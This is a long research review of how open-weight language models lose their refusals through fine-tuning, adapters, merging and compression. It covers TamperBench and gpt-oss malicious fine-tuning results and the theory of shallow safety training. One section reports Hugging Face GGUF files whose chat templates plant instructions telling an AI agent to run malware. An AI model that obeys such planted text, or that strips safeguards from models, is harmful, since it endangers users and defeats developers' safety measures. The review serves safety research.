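Intent also affects which remedies can work. A company that weakened a model's refusals by mistake has good reason to repair the model if it fails a safety test, while someone who removed them deliberately will ignore or avoid the test. But a filter that looks for harmful training examples won't prevent accidental weakening, because the training data contains no such examples.

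Some people don't fit the categories neatly. Stokel-Walker quotes the developer of a tool for removing refusals, who says it only "turns a model into an answering machine". His users are malicious by Hossain and colleagues' definition because they want unrestricted behaviour, but many may have no harmful use in mind.

### Jailbreaks, activations and poisoned training data

Altered weights affect every conversation, including those where the user plainly asks for something harmful. A jailbreak has to work again in each new conversation, and the provider of a hosted model can see the prompt.

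Changes to activations are closer to changes in the weights. Activations are the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer while a model processes a text. The model computes them afresh each time, and someone who controls the running program can alter them on the way. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, group these changes with weight changes as "model tampering", as opposed to attacks on the input. The grouping makes sense, because both require access to the inside of the model, and the mathematics can be the same. Suppose a layer computes Wx and an attacker adds a fixed vector v to its output:

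Wx + v

Storing v among a layer's weights, as a constant term, would give exactly the same result. In practice, the stored version is copied along with the file, while the run-time version works only where the attacker controls the program. The run-time attack in TamperBench, which alters internal representations without changing the weights, also raised harmfulness comparatively little in models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

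Poisoning the original training data is a separate problem, because there is no earlier, intact θ to compare with the result. Li and colleagues leave it out of their survey, saying it requires different resources from the attacker and different assumptions from the defender. They do include poisoned fine-tuning data, where someone slips bad examples into a dataset that another person will use. This is the most common assumption about what an attacker can do in the research they reviewed.

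### Hard cases

In most borderline cases, you can tell whether a threat is weight-level by swapping only the weights, keeping the prompt and surrounding software the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors placed before the user's message. The vectors need not correspond to real words, and training adjusts them while the model's own weights stay fixed. For the 8B Llama model, a soft prompt of 20 positions would contain 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 trained numbers. Li and colleagues count prefix tuning, a close relative, as a form of fine-tuning. A soft prompt that a supplier ships to precede every user's message works like a small set of extra weights and should be classed with them, whereas one that someone inserts only into their own session is more like a change to activations.

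An adapter that the user can remove clearly counts as a weight-level threat, because attaching it changes the model's behavior even though the base weights stay the same. Several teams can share one base model and each add their own adapter (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The same base model could therefore refuse a request from one team and answer it for another, and a safety test of the base model alone would not reveal the difference.

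Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, and it can produce a weight-level threat even if each of those models is harmless. As a toy example, suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is above zero, and one harmful request scores 1.0. Two customised versions of the model each lower that score to 0.4, so both still refuse. Adding both sets of changes to the original model lowers the score by 0.6 twice, to −0.2, and the merged model answers. Averaging the two versions would leave the score at 0.4. Effects in real networks don't add this neatly, so the only safe course is to test the merged model itself.

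Compression replaces each weight with a nearby value that takes less storage, so a compressed copy has new weights θ′ even when its maker intends no change in behaviour. Compression counts as a threat if it weakens safeguards. *Mind the Gap* describes a deliberate attack in which malicious behaviour stays hidden at full precision and appears in the compressed copy. The model to assess is therefore the one people run, since a clean test result for the full-precision original does not establish that the compressed copy is safe.

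The malicious files found on Hugging Face in November 2026 are not a weight-level threat. They were in GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers. Besides the weights, a GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a report for the security site Malspark, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious ones from two uploaders.

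An account called Mir2k published two models with a Windows trojan at the end of each file, beyond the part that ordinary programs load. Several days after the first upload, the account replaced the chat templates with ones instructing the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if someone ran it. Three models from another account, timdedid, contained no trojan, but their templates inserted a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script.

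Neither trick involved the weights. The model received the altered template as part of the prompt. Düzgün's clean-up tool does the swap test in reverse by rebuilding such a file without the hidden parts. The weights stay the same, and the malicious behaviour disappears.

The files may still have contained another kind of weight-level change. All five repositories advertised "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, terms for models whose usual refusals have been removed. If the labels were accurate, users got the altered weights they wanted along with a hidden attack.

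The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by November 27, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the number of downloads is not the number of victims, despite Düzgün's headline. Loading a Mir2k file was not enough to start the trojan, and nobody knows how many computers it infected. Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29, though one of the files was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

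HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (May 2026) described an earlier attack, in which a fake copy of an OpenAI release used its loading script to install software that steals information. The copy had more than 200,000 downloads, and the attack did not involve the model's behaviour. Düzgün also cites *EvilModel* (2021), a demonstration that hid malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. This changes the weights but uses them only as storage, so it is an ordinary malware problem unless the model's behaviour changes too.

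## Loss of refusals after fine-tuning, and what the modified model can do

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on three kinds of data and measured how often each model then helped with harmful requests. The models were Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers could change only through the company's fine-tuning service. The test had 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 uses prohibited under the two companies' policies. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for harmfulness, before and after fine-tuning.

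| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no harmful content, written to make the model obedient | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Everyday instructions, first collection | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Everyday instructions, second collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
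| Questions about images | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each kind of data. The figures for the obedience examples are the highest reached across several training lengths.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed most of its refusals and cost less than 20 cents. Training the Llama model on ten examples took only five steps of gradient descent. Developers, by contrast, use thousands or even millions of examples in safety training. OpenAI's screening of customers' training data at the time did not prevent these results.

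Training on the harmless collections weakened refusals less, but that result matters most to a company with no bad intentions. Before training on the first collection, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave an answer with the highest harmfulness rating to 1 of 330 requests. Afterwards it did so for 53, even though the researchers had followed the official training guidelines. More aggressive training generally weakened refusals further.

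In both models, fine-tuning on each harmless dataset weakened refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more than most others. Qi and colleagues suggested that the developers' safety examples might have covered these topics less well, though they couldn't rule out a bias in the pretraining data.

More training on harmless data did not always produce more harmful answers. Qi and colleagues thought this was probably because an over-trained model gets worse at answering harmful requests too. A low harmfulness rate after heavy fine-tuning may therefore mean the model has become less competent.

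Other teams reported similar results around the same time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several, including one that used an adapter to undo the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for under $200. Hadley puts the refusal rate after such an attack at roughly 1%. But each team chose its own models, requests and judge, so we can't use their percentages to tell whether some models resist fine-tuning better than others.

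### TamperBench's worst-case results

Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to allow such comparisons. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each. Five of these were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, but they generally did little better than the original.

Of the nine kinds of tampering, six train the model on harmful examples, two train it on harmless ones, and one alters its internal activations while it runs. The search ran 40 trials for each of the 189 pairings of a model with a kind of tampering, or 7,560 in all. The scores below are the most harmful results within the 10% limit on lost ability.

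For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Since every refusal scores 0,

average score = share of requests answered × average quality of the answers

Quality can't exceed 1, so a model with an average of 0.74 over all requests must have answered at least 74% of them. If its answers had an average quality of 0.8, it answered 92.5% of the requests.

Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst-case scores after modification were all between 0.86 and 0.90. Meta's substantial safety training made a large difference to Llama-3-8B-Instruct as released, but almost none to its worst-case score of 0.88. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which started with much weaker safeguards, reached 0.90.

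The choice of method also made little difference. The six methods that used harmful examples had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84 across the 21 models. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training examples with ideas from jailbreak prompts, had the highest average and did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained only an adapter, so limiting the number of weights an attacker may train would have offered little protection.

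Each score is the best of 40 trials, so it doesn't show how often a first attempt would succeed. Qi and colleagues got large effects without a comparable search, which suggests that first attempts would often succeed, at least with the older models.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, with little loss of ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two methods that used harmless data averaged 0.35 on harmfulness, compared with 0.85 for the malicious methods. Because the search selected for harm, 0.35 probably overstates the damage a company would do by accident.

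### Opposite patterns in Llama and Qwen

Hossain and colleagues also compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions the developer had further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If safety training left some lasting protection, the trained versions should score lower than the base models after tampering.

In the Qwen3 family, the trained models generally scored lower for harmfulness than their base models after malicious modification. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious methods and reached 0.85 in the worst case, compared with 0.84 and 0.89 for its base model. The 0.6B, 1.7B and 8B models showed similar differences. The trained models refused more often but also gave poorer answers to harmful requests, so surviving refusals explain only part of the difference.

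The Llama 3 models showed the opposite. The instruction-trained versions usually scored higher than their base models after tampering, most clearly at 1 billion weights and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. Both versions refused at about the same rate, so the higher scores seemed to come from better answers. Instruction training had taught the models to give clear, detailed replies, and they still did so after losing their refusals.

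The two model families gave opposite results, so they do not support a general rule about whether further training makes a model easier or harder to tamper with. The differences in worst-case scores were also modest. A developer deciding whether to release a model would need to tamper with that model and measure what happens.

### Larger models

Most of TamperBench's models are small by current standards, but Hossain and colleagues also ran a few tests on larger ones. For these, they tried 30 configurations per test instead of 40 and trained the adapters on only 64 harmful examples.

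| Model family and kind of tampering | Score at 8B | Score of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, adapter trained on harmful examples | 0.83 | 0.93 (70B) |
| Qwen3, adapter trained on harmful examples | 0.81 | 0.86 (32B) |
| Qwen3, jailbreak-tuning | 0.89 | 0.88 (32B) |

Larger size did not protect the models, and the two increases could mean that larger models write better harmful answers once they stop refusing. But three comparisons are too few to establish a trend, and Hossain and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary.

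### Willingness and ability

A high StrongREJECT score is better evidence that a model will comply with harmful requests than that it can do so competently. The clearest case is Qwen3-8B, whose MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18% in the search without an ability limit. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers, so guessing would score a little over 10%.

Low scores can mislead in the same way, because a model that gives off-topic answers can look safer than one that understands the question. Mistral's base model scored only 0.31 before tampering, less than half the score of the instruction-trained version. Hossain and colleagues read its outputs and concluded that it probably scored low because it followed instructions poorly.

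The limit on lost ability removes the worst cases, but it isn't exact. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it from 10% to 20%, measured harmfulness rose further, with large jumps for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. To save computing time, they also used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that gets 45% of them right, the 95% margin of sampling error is about

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 560) ≈ 0.041

or 4.1 percentage points, while a tenth of the model's score is 4.5 points. Comparing the same questions before and after tampering would reduce this error. Even so, a model close to the limit could fall on either side of it by chance. The loss in Qwen3-8B was 41 points, far too large for sampling error to explain.

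An MMLU-Pro score is also an indirect measure of danger. It can show that a modified model still reasons about as well as the original, but not whether either model could help someone culture a pathogen or break into a network. Hadley makes a similar distinction with what he calls uplift, the difference between what a person could put together from public sources and what the model provides. A model that complies with every harmful request but produces only detailed nonsense provides no uplift.

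*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that removing refusals exposes abilities already in the weights. An attacker can also train a model to get better at a dangerous task, and measuring the result requires a different kind of experiment.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this process malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers had usually tested whether the version they were about to release would refuse harmful requests. Such tests are of limited use when anyone can retrain the model afterwards.

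The researchers assumed an attacker much better equipped than someone spending 20 cents on a fine-tuning service. This attacker has technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers simulated the attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. It then refused almost no unsafe requests, and its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, held up. They next trained it to be more capable in each field. For biology, it practised on specialist questions and learned to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, it practised on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player finds a flaw in a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves hidden text.

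OpenAI's threshold for concern is a level it calls High, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below High. The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version of o3 trained not to refuse and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

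| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
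| Average of four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

The test with long answers shows that much of an apparent gain in ability can come from a model's willingness to answer. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, so its score didn't measure what it knew. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. On finding errors in protocols, where refusals weren't a major obstacle, the fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts despite training aimed at that skill.

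Wallace and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned gpt-oss underperforms o3. It did on most of OpenAI's own tests, but the two performed about equally on SecureBio's. o3 was also not the most capable closed model for biology at the time, as OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology. The comparison supports the narrower claim that fine-tuned gpt-oss had not clearly surpassed o3, which was below the High threshold.

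Malicious fine-tuning barely improved the models' performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to carry out a series of steps, and no model succeeded on any of them without hints.

Removing refusals could not have helped, because the original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Browsing didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model left the browser unused 74% of the time, and what it found there helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for such tasks, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more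 training on hacking added little.

The researchers also tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make this many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

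Another comparison tested whether OpenAI had reduced gpt-oss's knowledge of biology by filtering its pretraining data. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in the same way. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this result doesn't show that stricter filtering would fail.

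According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this fine-tuning. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### What the gpt-oss study leaves open

OpenAI used its own training methods and a large budget, so its results are stronger evidence of what a capable attacker could do than a quick attempt to remove refusals would be. They are still not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and gave the models only simple tools. An attacker might also gain more by restoring the biology documents that had been filtered out of the training data. Most of the tests measured harmless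 stand-ins for the difficult steps in an attack.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three other open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, but fine-tuned only gpt-oss and didn't give the others the same tools. The other models' scores therefore understate the worst an attacker could do with them. The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk, so OpenAI's case for releasing it is stronger than the comparison suggests.

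The argument for releasing gpt-oss relied partly on how little it added to what was already available. If developers apply that reasoning to one model after another, the small increases can add up to a large one. If every new open model scores two points above the best existing one, ten releases raise the best score by 20 points, even though no single release looks important. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

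In the study, fine-tuning added little to gpt-oss's cybersecurity ability because the model was poor at long tasks in general. Open models have since improved a great deal at those tasks, so this reassuring result is the one in the study least likely to carry over to later models.

### Stronger open models in 2026

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which NIST published in July 2026 and updated in August, shows how quickly open-weight models improved at cyberattacks. One test used a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity a month earlier, reached step 11.

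OpenAI used different simulated networks in 2025, so the scores are not directly comparable. But no model in that study completed any network unaided, and a year later a model with downloadable weights sometimes could. The simulation is still easier than a real attack because its designers built in a route through the network, there are no defenders, and the model starts with access.

The evaluators tested Kimi K3 unmodified, with its safeguards in place, and these did not stop it from trying to attack the network or write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Fine-tuning to remove refusals would therefore have added little on these tasks. Kimi K3's results are a minimum for what someone could do with the downloaded weights, since an attacker can always use the original version. Further training on hacking, of the kind OpenAI tried with gpt-oss, might improve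 those results.

Hadley's pilot study for Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 of their replies to requests related to terrorism. The models fully refused 57% of the requests overall, but two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100%. Every request was a single message with no follow-up, so ordinary models could well comply more often with a more persistent user.

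Those two figures measure willingness. Hadley warns that removing refusals can also damage a model's performance, and says the effect on the largest models is uncertain. He reports a demonstration on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, but in July 2026 he wrote that nobody outside Moonshot could say how Kimi K3 would behave after similar treatment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, too many for a home computer to run. Hadley calls this a practical obstacle, not a safety feature, because anyone with enough hardware could run a modified copy and sell access to it.

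In 2026, TamperBench measured refusals and general knowledge in mostly small models, Hadley measured compliance, and the Kimi K3 assessment measured hacking ability in an unmodified model. None of them did what OpenAI did with gpt-oss: remove a leading open model's refusals, train it further for a dangerous task, and then measure its ability. Together, the results give good reason to expect that a modified version of a strong open model would comply with harmful requests and be able to carry them out, but they do not show how capable it would be.

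### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models can still do things that no downloadable model can. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the most capable American models reached step 28.5 of the simulated attack on average, and the two best completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. The difference was larger in a test of exploit writing based on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable models wrote exploits that could run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The evaluators had turned off the American models' external safeguards for these tests, so refusals explain little of the difference.

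The gap depends heavily on the task. Amazon (2026) published a broad comparison when it released the open-weight model Ergo on December 1. The table shows some results. "Previous closed" means the better of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Amazon describes as the previous generation.

| Test | Best open-weight | Best current closed | Best previous closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
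| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 63.3 | 65.2 | 20.8 |
| ProgramBench (coding) | 24.1 | 68.8 | 21.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 9.0 |
| Amazon's own test of very long tasks | 20.5 | 72.6 | 7.3 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, had the best open-weight score on the first four tests, and Ergo had the best on the last. On DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored every closed model in the comparison. On very long tasks, the best closed model scored more than three times as high as Ergo. Amazon ran most of the tests itself and had a product to promote, so small differences don't mean much, but the overall pattern is clear. On all 12 tests, the best open-weight model beat both closed models of the previous generation, and on 11 of them it trailed the best current closed model.

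Hossain and colleagues describe the lag as only several months, but the 2024 report they cite, by the research group Epoch AI, found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. Either way, abilities now available only through a monitored service are likely to appear later in weights that anyone can modify. Long tasks deserve particular attention, because weakness at them limited gpt-oss in OpenAI's hacking tests.

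General scores may be a poor guide to a model's dangerous abilities if its developer has tried to limit them. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the data and practice tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want to release weights that would advance the frontier of AI hacking. If the removal worked, Kimi K3.1 Pro could be close to the best closed models at writing software but much further behind them at attacking it. Someone would have to fine-tune the model on hacking tasks and retest it to find out how long that gap would last.

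## Why refusals are lost so easily

Brief fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken refusals that took far more data to train. Researchers have looked for the cause in the first words of a reply, a small set of weights, the region around the model's weights, and the path training takes through that region. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

### Shallow safety training

Most refusals begin with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers argue that safety training changes little besides these openings, so altering the opening can change the whole reply.

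The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(the rest | x, first token)

Safety training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. Suppose the two factors are 0.001 and 0.9, so the model gives the harmful answer 0.09% of the time. If later training raises the first factor to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged, the model gives the harmful answer 45% of the time.

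Models without safety training gave some evidence for this. The base version of Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, and for Gemma's base version it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had learned in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Similarly, when the researchers started the safety-trained Llama model's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to answer harmfully 42.1% of the time.

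Qi and colleagues also compared each safety-trained model with its base version, token by token, along a set of harmful answers. At each position they computed the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

The divergence between two models is zero if they give each token the same probability. If only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them 90% and 10% while the other gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.76. For both pairs of models, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

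Ordinary training methods do little to teach a model to refuse partway through a reply. People who write example replies don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, so once it always refuses from the first word, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that could be penalized.

This pattern would also make refusals quick to unlearn. In the toy example with "Sorry", the gradient for the correct token's score was its probability minus 1. A safety-trained model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability near 0, so its gradient is close to −1. A later token with a probability of 0.9 has a gradient of −0.1. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at the first few tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after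 two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Harmless data also produced large early gradients, but for a different reason. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas many task datasets go straight to the answer. The model therefore assigns high probability to openings that the data lacks, and Qi and colleagues suspect that correcting this also affects the openings of refusals. On two harmless datasets, the attack success rate reached 13.6% and 22.1% within ten steps, and only 14.9% and 25.5% after more than 600.

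An experiment showed that the first few tokens of a reply matter more than the others for preserving refusals. A penalty added to the fine-tuning loss kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's and left the rest of the reply almost unconstrained. After training on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. A weak penalty on every token only reduced the rate to 86.2%. A strong penalty on every token reduced it to 0.5% but also prevented useful learning. After training on school mathematics problems with the strong penalty, the model solved 2.1% of them, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty can serve as a safeguard only if whoever controls the training wants the refusals to survive.

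Shallow safety training may not fully explain why fine-tuning removes refusals, because deeper training did not prevent it in one experiment. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued harmfully only 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Fine-tuning on harmful data still undid its safety training, though in several cases less severely than before. The extra training used only 256 harmful requests and started from a finished model, so a more thorough version might do better. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, describes deeper safety training as necessary but not sufficient in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*.

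A model that has failed to refuse still seems to recognize harm as its reply continues. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined internal states partway through harmful replies, at tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The further a reply had gone, the more clearly those states separated harmful content from harmless content. The effect of safety training also isn't always concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before committing to an answer, and in that model the effect is spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision.

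### A small part of the network

Refusals may also depend on only a small part of the network. Jain and colleagues subtracted a layer's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

In the small models, the weight change from safety training (ΔW) strongly affected the internal states for unsafe requests but barely affected those for safe ones, and it acted through a few directions. After safety training, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among unsafe requests, compared with 12% among safe ones. The two kinds of request formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers, and the Llama models showed the same clustering.

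They also moved further along the same line by replacing W with W(before) + αΔW, where α = 1 gives the safety-trained model. Values above 1 made the more weakly trained models harder to jailbreak without harming their performance on safe requests, which suggests that ΔW encodes the refusal behavior.

Other studies have also found that refusal depends on a small part of a model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) cites a study by Wei and colleagues in which changing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed refusals, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

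Refusals are concentrated in a tiny part of an enormous space, which explains why someone who changes the right weights can do so much damage. But this makes it harder to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals, since training on mathematics problems, for example, should leave that part mostly unchanged.

### The safety basin

Random changes to the weights do miss it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of a chat model along a chosen direction and measured the attack success rate S at each point:

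f(α) = S(θ + αd)

For a random direction, they drew every number in d from a normal distribution, then rescaled each layer i to match the size of that layer's weights:

dᵢ = (random dᵢ / ‖random dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

With this scaling, α = 0.1 changes every layer by a tenth of its norm. Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. In all four, refusals held up over a range of α around zero and then collapsed almost at once. They call this range the safety basin. General ability, by contrast, was highest at the original weights and declined gradually in every direction.

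Part of the steepness may come from the measurement. The researchers made the models' output deterministic, so a model keeps refusing until another opening scores higher than the refusal, and then it switches. If "Sorry" scores 2 and "Sure" scores 1, narrowing the gap by 0.9 doesn't change the reply. They also detected refusals by keyword search, on only 80 requests.

For fine-tuning, they replaced the random direction with the line from the original weights θ to the fine-tuned weights θ′:

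d = θ′ − θ

Researchers trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples for five passes and saved the weights after each one. Each pass moved the weights further from their starting point, and by the end they were outside the basin, the region around the original weights where the model still refuses harmful requests. When the researchers added 100 safety examples to the training data, the weights stayed inside the basin and the model kept its refusals.

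The distances in the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Along a random direction, α = 0.5 means a change half the size of each layer's norm, whereas along the fine-tuning line, α = 1 means the whole fine-tuning change, however small. The basin's width in random directions therefore doesn't show how much fine-tuning a model can withstand.

A theorem from Springer and colleagues helps to explain the contrast. If refusals depend on d directions out of n, a random change to the weights has, on average, a fraction d/n of its squared length along those directions. For a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that fraction is one in 8 million. If the damage grows with the square of the movement along the sensitive directions, and all of them matter equally, a change aimed entirely at them does 8 million times as much harm as the average random change of the same length.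 Similarly, a worst-case change to an image affects a classifier far more than random noise does.

Peng and colleagues hoped that the shape of the basin would predict how well a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. Their score, VISAGE, takes 100 minus the attack success rate and averages it over random changes to the weights, leaving out those that broke refusals completely. Llama-2 scored 85.3, and Vicuna scored 73.3 in one table and 77.4 in another. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 85.2% on a set of 520 requests and Vicuna had 89.2%. The model with the higher score did hold up better, but only by four percentage points, and two models are too few to validate a ranking. The researchers also fine-tuned only on data that included harmful examples, so their experiments don't explain why harmless training would move a model out of the basin.

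### The fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues propose an answer: training on harmless data may start out in a safe direction and then curve towards the sensitive weights.

Take a model with two weights, u and v, both starting at zero. Refusals depend on v and not at all on u. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is

L = −u − a × u × v

where a is a constant. The gradient for v is −au. At the start u is zero, so this gradient is zero too, and the first step of training moves only u. Anyone who checked only that step would conclude that the data was safe. But as u grows, a force on v appears and grows with it. With u increasing at a rate of about 1, v moves at a rate of about at, and after time t it has drifted by

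v ≈ ½at²

which is the formula for a body accelerating from rest. The safety-trained model sits at the lowest point of the refusal loss, where the slope is zero, so small movements cost an amount that depends on the square of the distance. With λ as the curvature there, the loss is

½λv² ≈ ½λ(½at²)² = λa²t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 2⁴, or 16. With λ = 8 and a = 1, the loss is about 0.0001 at t = 0.1, 0.0016 at t = 0.2 and 0.026 at t = 0.4. A failure that looks sudden could therefore be the later part of a smooth curve.

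The paper makes the same argument for any number of weights. With g as the fine-tuning gradient at the start and ∇g as the matrix of its rates of change, the weights at time t are

θ(t) = θ(0) − tg + ½t²(∇g)g + an error of order t³

Springer and colleagues set three conditions on the model and the data. Refusals must depend sharply on a few directions in weight space and hardly at all on the rest. The gradient g must have almost no component along those few directions. The term (∇g)g, which bends the path of fine-tuning, must have a substantial component along them.

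The derivation also assumes that the safety-trained model already behaves exactly as its developer intended, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition on the loss near the starting point. The derivation treats training as a continuous process, while real training takes finite steps and usually adjusts the raw gradient. Another appendix covers the case where the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move. In that case, the law holds only if the path bends faster than the directions rotate.

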